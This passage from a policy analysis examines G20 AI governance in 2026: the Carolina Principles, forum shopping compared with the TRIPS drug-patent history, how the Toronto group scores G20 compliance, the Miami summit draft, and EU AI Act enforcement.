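Supporters of separation also worry about building institutions too early. The Next Web, which otherwise criticizes the American position, fairly summarizes their argument that a body created now would rest on a poor understanding of the technology and be slow to correct later. The EU's AI Act is a small example. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers have since made models much more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which a count of training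 operations doesn't measure.

But the European Commission can change that threshold without passing a new law, and Hassabis wants his testing body to update its benchmarks regularly. Early rules are dangerous mainly when nobody can revise them. The argument is also much weaker against bodies that only collect information. If governments had set up a shared list of AI incidents in 2024 with the wrong categories, they could have changed the categories and kept the reports. Existing regulators have the same problem, since legislators designed them for older technologies.

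### Growth commitments without the risk evidence

The events of early September illustrate what critics of separation fear. The finance ministers had Bailey's warning about frontier models but largely left AI to the innovation ministers. Kirton counts 41 commitments in the Asheville text, and only one was on AI itself. The innovation ministers then adopted 24 clauses on speeding up new technologies, without mentioning Bailey's letter, the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel.

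Defenders of separate talks can reply that each government can still draw on its cabinet, security agencies and regulators for evidence on risk when it turns broad principles into rules. The Carolina Principles leave plenty of room for that. But the argument is less convincing because not every member has a testing institute, as Britain and Japan do.

A government that cannot test AI models itself has to rely on what others choose to publish, and may know little more about a new model than the company selling it tells it.

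### Forum shopping: how drug patents moved from one body to another

Political scientists call a group of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a "regime complex". Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of who controls crop genes. Because nobody has the authority to decide which body's rules come first, governments can go "forum shopping", taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the answer they want.

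Patents on medicines are a well-documented case, much of which Laurence Helfer analyses in *Regime Shifting* (2004). In the early 1980s WIPO was the main forum for patents. Developing countries had a majority there and wanted looser obligations. The United States wanted stricter ones, and talks on revising the main patent treaty broke down. India and Brazil, among others, did not grant patents on medicines themselves, so local companies could make cheap copies.

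The United States, with European and Japanese support, then took the subject to trade negotiations that began in 1986. They had far more leverage there because they could offer to buy more textiles and farm goods, and Washington could threaten tariffs against countries that refused. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and required members of the new WTO to grant 20-year patents, including on medicines. Members that broke the rules risked trade sanctions. Poorer countries got extra time to comply, and India had until 2005.

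Trade officials had made a health policy with little input from health officials. By 2000 a year's HIV treatment with patented drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient, and in 2001 an Indian company offered a generic version for about $350. Developing countries did their own forum shopping by taking the issue to the World Health Organization, which in 1999 gained a mandate to study how trade agreements affect public health, and to UN human rights bodies. In November 2001 WTO members declared at Doha that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

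The United States later obtained stricter protection for drug companies' data in trade deals with countries such as Chile and Morocco, where it negotiated with one smaller partner at a time.

Something similar is happening with AI. The United States stayed away from the negotiating table in Cape Town in 2025, and the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warned that it risked being left out. A year later, the United States chaired the G20 and used it to promote light regulation. It discusses sensitive supply chains in Pax Silica and objects to the UN's role. China favours the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes, and also works through the BRICS group and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group, as The Next Web (2026) reported in June. The EU raises testing at the G7. None of this is improper, but it can leave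 a question they all need to settle without a forum they all accept.

Scholars disagree about who gains from keeping talks apart. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit from many narrow bodies, because weaker states find it harder to build coalitions and trade support across issues. Robert Keohane and David Victor are more hopeful in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They think loosely linked bodies can adapt faster than one comprehensive treaty, and can make progress when governments can't agree on one.

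The patent case supports both views. Rich countries gained most from the first move, but overlapping forums also gave poorer countries a way to fight back, which they would have lacked if the WTO had been the only forum. But it took them six years to get the Doha declaration, and many people with HIV died in the meantime.

The comparison with AI has limits. Unlike TRIPS, the Carolina Principles aren't binding, so a country that regrets signing at Chapel Hill can ignore the text without facing sanctions. That also makes the G20 less attractive to a government that wants to force others to change. The more worrying resemblance is that trade officials acted first and received the evidence of harm years later.

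### Who loses a say

When testing moves to expert bodies, countries outside those bodies lose influence over it. The joint test that Singapore's institute led included Telugu, a language spoken mostly in India. India doesn't belong to the network that ran the test, so its officials had no formal part in deciding which harms to test for or what counted as an acceptable answer. The Next Web reported in June that the G7 also had not consulted the global South about its "trusted partner" framework for access to frontier models.

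The best reply is that a seat in the network has little value without people qualified to fill it. The network publishes its guidance, so Brazil can use it without having helped to write it. Membership isn't only for rich countries, since Kenya belongs and isn't in the G20 in its own right. Governments that want a broader discussion have the UN panel and the Global Dialogue.

This addresses the complaint about methods better than the complaint about access. Publishing a test lets a Brazilian engineer copy it, but doesn't give Brazil a place on a list of trusted partners. The Next Web observes that countries that neither build models nor regulate them effectively have the most to gain from international standards and the least power to insist on them. These countries would do better if the expert bodies admitted more members and answered questions from the G20 and the UN, though the tests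 could stay with the specialists.

### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Evidence could narrow some of these disagreements, because they are about facts. Kratsios credits light rules for American progress in AI, but the United States also has more investment capital and most of the leading companies, and researchers could try to separate these causes. Testers will be able to check Hassabis's forecast about open-weight models in January 2028. They can also find out how well test results predict what a model does after release. The effect of narrow agendas is harder to judge from the G20's own record, which has only a handful of meetings to compare.

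Other arguments would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. Two ministers might agree that a model has a one in a thousand chance of enabling a catastrophe, yet one might still release it to get medical advances sooner while the other refused. Governments would still have to decide how much control over their own laws to give up for common rules. A poor country would still have to choose whether to spend its few experts on testing foreign models or on getting AI into its clinics.

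The dispute over open-weight models involves both facts and priorities. The testing institutes can study how much such a model helps an attacker, but how much a country should give up to avoid relying on American companies depends on its priorities. The June order against Anthropic's models probably changed some governments' views on that tradeoff. An official in Jakarta who watched Washington cut off foreign users overnight might accept a higher risk of misuse in exchange for a model that no other government can withdraw.

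## Does G20 agreement change what governments do about AI?

G20 members usually act in line with what they have agreed about AI, but it is hard to show that they do so because of the agreement. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored members' follow-up since leaders first met in 2008. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave full marks on AI to all 20 members it assessed. It did not score the African Union, which joined the G20 at that summit in September 2023.

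### How the researchers score a promise

The group first identifies the commitments in the leaders' declaration. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) defines a commitment as a precise, collective and politically binding promise about future action. Whether a sentence counts often depends on its verb. "Pledge", "agree" and "endorse" signal a commitment, "promote" and "support" sometimes do, and "welcome" and "urge" normally don't.

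Leaders made 290 commitments at New Delhi, and the group chose nine to track. It looks for commitments that reflect the host's priorities and the breadth of the agenda, and that members can act on within a year in ways researchers can measure. These criteria are practical, but they tend to exclude promises that take longer to carry out, which may be the hardest to keep.

Coders then search public documents and news reports for evidence of what each member did before the next summit. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what was promised. The group averages the members' scores and converts the average, S, into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1). This makes the results look better than many readers would expect. If every member only partly kept a promise, the group would report 50%, and if half kept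 it fully and half partly, it would report 75%.

The coders are scholars, students and professionals, many of them volunteers. They work in many languages, sometimes with Google Translate, and can miss a programme that a government did little to publicise. The group publishes the evidence behind each score, so anyone can check it, and will change a score if new material is found.

### Full marks for New Delhi, mixed marks for Rome

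At New Delhi, leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Two years earlier, in Rome, they had promised to advance the 2019 AI Principles while considering the needs of small firms. *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022), a joint project between the Toronto group and a Russian state academy, scored the Rome promise much more strictly.

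| | Rome, 2021 | New Delhi, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for full marks | Strong action in five areas, some of it aimed at small firms | Some action on cooperation and some on governance |
| Full compliance (+1) | Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States, European Union | All 20 members assessed |
| Partial compliance (0) | Australia, Canada, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Türkiye | None |
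| No compliance (−1) | South Africa | None |
| Average | +0.45 (73%) | +1.00 (100%) |

This isn't evidence of progress, because the coders applied a looser standard to New Delhi than to Rome. For Rome, they required concrete steps backed by money, legislation or new institutions, in research, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. A government that only took part in discussions got no credit. For New Delhi, taking part was enough, because discussions were much of what leaders had promised. Members did not need a new initiative, and even a public statement reaffirming the goal could count.

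The other New Delhi scores fit this pattern. The AI commitment scored highest of the nine, followed by a promise to "undertake work" on access to climate funds. A promise to take steps towards closing the gender pay gap came last, at 70%. Russia had the lowest overall score, 50%, but still got full marks on AI. Members seem to comply best with promises to continue discussions, though nine commitments are too few to prove much.

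A high score is also a poor measure of how much a summit mattered. Members regard the response to the 2008 financial crisis as one of the G20's greatest achievements, yet the average scores for both 2009 summits, in London and Pittsburgh, were only 62%, compared with 85% for New Delhi.

### Consistent with a promise, or caused by it?

The main weakness of the scores is that coders record whether a government did something that fits the promise, but the scoring guidelines for the two AI commitments do not require evidence that the government acted because of the promise.

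Argentina shows the problem. Raina and Batra credit it with a seminar on web accessibility and AI held ten days after the New Delhi summit. The seminar was the third in a series, and officials had probably planned it before the leaders met. They also credit Argentina for a UN resolution on AI that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024, so every other G20 country could claim the same credit. In May 2024, Argentina joined a group of countries supporting the G7's Hiroshima process. These are real examples of cooperation, but they took place in other forums, and most would probably have happened even if the New Delhi declaration had never mentioned AI.

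The stricter test used for Rome doesn't solve this. The first items Dawe and colleagues list for Argentina are technology grants dated 1 November 2021. That was the day after the summit ended, too soon for the government to have designed a grant programme in response.

A rough test of the G20's effect is to compare members that had another reason to follow the AI Principles with those that didn't. The wording came from the OECD, whose members had already accepted it. If the G20 text had done nothing elsewhere, countries outside the OECD might have lagged behind. In the Rome scores, four of the eight G20 countries outside the OECD got full marks, as did five of the 11 inside it. That is consistent with the G20 having spread the principles, but equally consistent with governments everywhere investing in AI because they wanted growth. Two of the eight, Argentina and Brazil, had also signed up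 to the OECD text separately.

The Global Governance Program argues more generally that commitments should be taken seriously because leaders probably wouldn't spend so much time negotiating them if they didn't mean to comply. This is only partly convincing, because delegations also spend hours making sure a text doesn't oblige them to do anything new. The qualifiers in the Chapel Hill statement look like the result of such work.

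### What members think of their digital work

G20 members rate the group's work on digitalisation and innovation favourably. In the survey for the G20@20 review, which South Africa's G20 Presidency published in November 2025, 95% of the members that answered considered this work at least somewhat effective, and only one disagreed. By comparison, 30% considered the G20 somewhat ineffective on trade.

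Three-quarters of the governments (15) called the 2019 AI Principles a milestone, and nearly 60% put a 2023 framework for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) among the G20's most effective results. But only two members noted that the AI Principles had influenced national policy, and they gave part of the credit to a separate Japanese idea about letting data flow across borders. Others may have seen effects that they didn't write down.

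The review isn't a fully independent check on the Toronto scores, because the G20 Research Group helped to prepare it. The OECD, whose principles the G20 had borrowed, also helped. Members were also less positive about follow-up in general, with 35% thinking the G20 had not been effective at implementing earlier commitments.

### Has anyone used the Carolina Principles?

No government, legislature or company appears to have cited the Carolina Principles in a decision since ministers agreed them on 2 September. Governments have published the texts and commented on them. Britain put the G20 ministers' statement on its website on 4 September. After the meeting, Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said his country would work towards "social implementation" of AI for growth, according to *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* on Nippon.com. The phrase means putting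 AI to use, which Japan was already trying to do.

On 11 September, nine days after China accepted the Carolina Principles, the Chinese state portal China.com.cn ran an article whose headline accused the United States of hiding selfish calculations in them. A state portal doesn't necessarily speak for the ministry that negotiated a text, but the article is a reminder that a government can join a consensus without wanting anyone to act on it.

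Three months is a short time for results to appear. A regulator may take a year or more to write a rule, and G20 leaders have not yet adopted the principles. A government could also follow the principles without citing them. The lack of citations is therefore weak evidence that the principles will never matter, though it is better evidence that they have not mattered yet.

Future compliance scores may not settle the question either. Ministers wrote that they "support" the principles and "aim to" carry them out, so it is debatable whether the clauses are commitments. If they are, some would be very easy to keep. In the last clause, for example, the ministers aim to promote "voluntary international cooperation" and the sharing of good practice, which is close to the New Delhi promise that everyone kept.

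If a regulator started estimating the cost of delaying a technology and cited the Carolina Principles as its reason, that would be fairly clear evidence of an effect. South Africa's exclusion from the meeting also allows a rough comparison. If several similar countries that signed changed their rules in the same way and South Africa didn't, the principles would be one possible explanation.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

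For the United States and China, the meeting at Chapel Hill may have been more useful than the text. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American and Chinese officials met there and that "we really talked about how we could work together", according to The Star. He also said he saw no reason to ease American restrictions on chip exports. AI was expected to be one of the main subjects when Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month.

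The G20 texts mostly omit the issues that divide the American and Chinese governments. Ministers did not mention chips. They encouraged wider access to trustworthy models, but not in a way that would resolve a complaint made that week by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, which criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China. No lasting American rule prohibits such sales, so the decision is largely Anthropic's, and the two governments could agree on a G20 statement without changing it.

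The United States has since hardened its position on chips with the licensing rule that took effect in November. Officials may still find it easier to call each other after two days in the same building, which could matter in an emergency. But that benefit would come from meeting, and the same officials could have met somewhere else. Xi and President Trump also had other chances to talk in 2026. Trump went to Beijing in May, and China was due to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group in Shenzhen in November.

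### What is known about the Miami declaration

The Carolina Principles are due for formal adoption at the leaders' summit on 14 and 15 December. The draft declaration is not public, so it is unclear whether it includes them and, if so, in what wording.

The Americans began working on its language in December 2025, according to one of the two delegates who spoke to Patrick. Both said that at the sherpas' second drafting session, in Washington on 29 and 30 June, the Americans wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". AI isn't on that list, but this may mean little because innovation has its own working group and the innovation ministers had not yet met. The sherpas discussed the draft again in Washington around the beginning of October, according to *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* ("On the way to the G20 summit,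 everything is going to plan"), a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

By December, negotiations over the G20 declaration were going less smoothly. Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's ambassador for the G20 and APEC, said the draft was at an advanced stage but that members still disagreed on some sections, particularly trade. RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) relays his remarks from an interview with the newspaper Izvestia. Izvestia also reports, from its own information, that the United States wants to update world trade rules in a way that would legitimise Trump's tariffs, and that other members object. Berdyev presented Russia as the country offering compromises, which gave him some reason to dwell on the disputes, but he did not name AI as one of them.

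A dispute over trade could still leave the Carolina Principles in a document that some leaders had not accepted, even if nobody objected to the principles themselves. Consensus applies to a whole declaration, and at Asheville Chinese objections to four paragraphs turned the finance ministers' text into a chair's statement. Something similar could happen in Miami. The hosts could avoid this by asking leaders to adopt the principles separately.

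If leaders do agree, their choice of verb will affect whether the agreement counts as a commitment. Under the Toronto manual, "endorse" would count and "welcome" normally wouldn't. The verb may matter less in the long run, since leaders only "welcomed" the AI Principles in 2019 and most members now consider them a milestone.

### Do governments end up using the same words?

Common wording is the best-supported of the possible effects of G20 agreement on coordination. Leaders or ministers have returned to the 2019 AI Principles under one presidency after another, including those of Saudi Arabia, Italy, India and South Africa. At Chapel Hill, G20 ministers again acknowledged "the G20's prior work on AI, notably the G20 AI Principles" in their objectives on skills, even though the United States, as chair, had dropped much else from South Africa's agenda.

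This saves time, because negotiators who disagree about a new sentence can fall back on an old one. A company that works in several countries will at least find familiar terms in those countries' policies.

There is much less evidence that the shared words have produced shared policies. At New Delhi in 2023, leaders also committed to a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that would maximise AI's benefits and take account of its risks. The European Union and the United States both agreed to this and can both say they kept the commitment, although the EU completed its AI Act the following year and the United States now recommends light rules.

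Leaders also keep using their own vocabulary for their own purposes. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' articles published before the meeting, includes one by Xi titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance". South Africa's presidency often used the word "equitable", and the Americans left it out of the innovation group's mandate.

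### Has the G20 put pressure on the EU?

The evidence that G20 agreement restrains members with stricter AI rules is weak. The United States had wanted members not to create new AI oversight bodies, but the EU already had one, the AI Office, and ministers did not ask for it to stop operating.

The EU has since moved towards tougher enforcement. On 2 August 2026, a month before the ministerial, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has used the milder powers, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to Euronews. Reuters said Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.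 The Commission had not announced any by 4 December, and an investigation need not lead to a fine.

European officials do not seem to have thought that agreeing to the Carolina Principles restricted what they could do, and as far as the wording goes, they were right. Canada's AI minister reacted in much the same way.

Pressure from a G20 text could take longer to work. A European politician who wants to weaken the AI Act can now point out that the EU itself accepted a text on the downsides of delay. But if the EU does relax its rules, it will be hard to credit the G20 with much of the change. The United States has also been using tariffs to push for looser rules, which is a far stronger form of pressure, and European companies have been asking for them too. In November 2025, before the American G20 presidency began, the Commission had already proposed postponing some of the Act's requirements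 for high-risk systems.

Smaller countries might feel the pressure more. A government that has no AI law and wants American investment may decide that writing one isn't worth the effort, and it could cite the Carolina Principles as a respectable reason. No such case is known, but one would be hard to spot because governments seldom announce decisions not to legislate.

### Have growth talks displaced safety talks?

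There is even less evidence that G20 meetings on growth have pushed safety talks aside. The main safety-focused meetings are still planned for 2027, with the next AI summit due in Geneva and the UN's Global Dialogue in New York. The network of testing institutes has continued to publish guidance, and the Financial Stability Board finished its practices for adopting AI six weeks after Chapel Hill. No government has publicly cited the G20 agreement as a reason to leave any of these bodies or cut its funding for them.

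The case for displacement is a little stronger within the G20. South Africa's AI task force, which at least discussed auditing and bias, had no successor in 2026, and the innovation ministers spent their two days on other topics. But the task force never worked on testing frontier models, so the Americans did not end a serious discussion of that subject, though the meeting they chaired could have started one.

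Displacement could also happen because officials have limited time. A country with only a few officials who understand AI may send them to a G20 meeting and have nobody free for a workshop on evaluation. Comparing attendance lists from before and after 2026 would show whether this is happening, especially for countries such as Indonesia and Mexico, which belong to the G20 but not to the testing network.

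Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. It started the AI safety summits, runs one of the leading testing institutes and coordinates the testing network, so it can contribute more to a discussion of frontier models than most G20 chairs. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, put AI and climate together in the title of his Global Governance Media article on the 2027 agenda. If Britain still leaves testing out of the innovation ministers' work, American preferences alone will no longer explain the omission.
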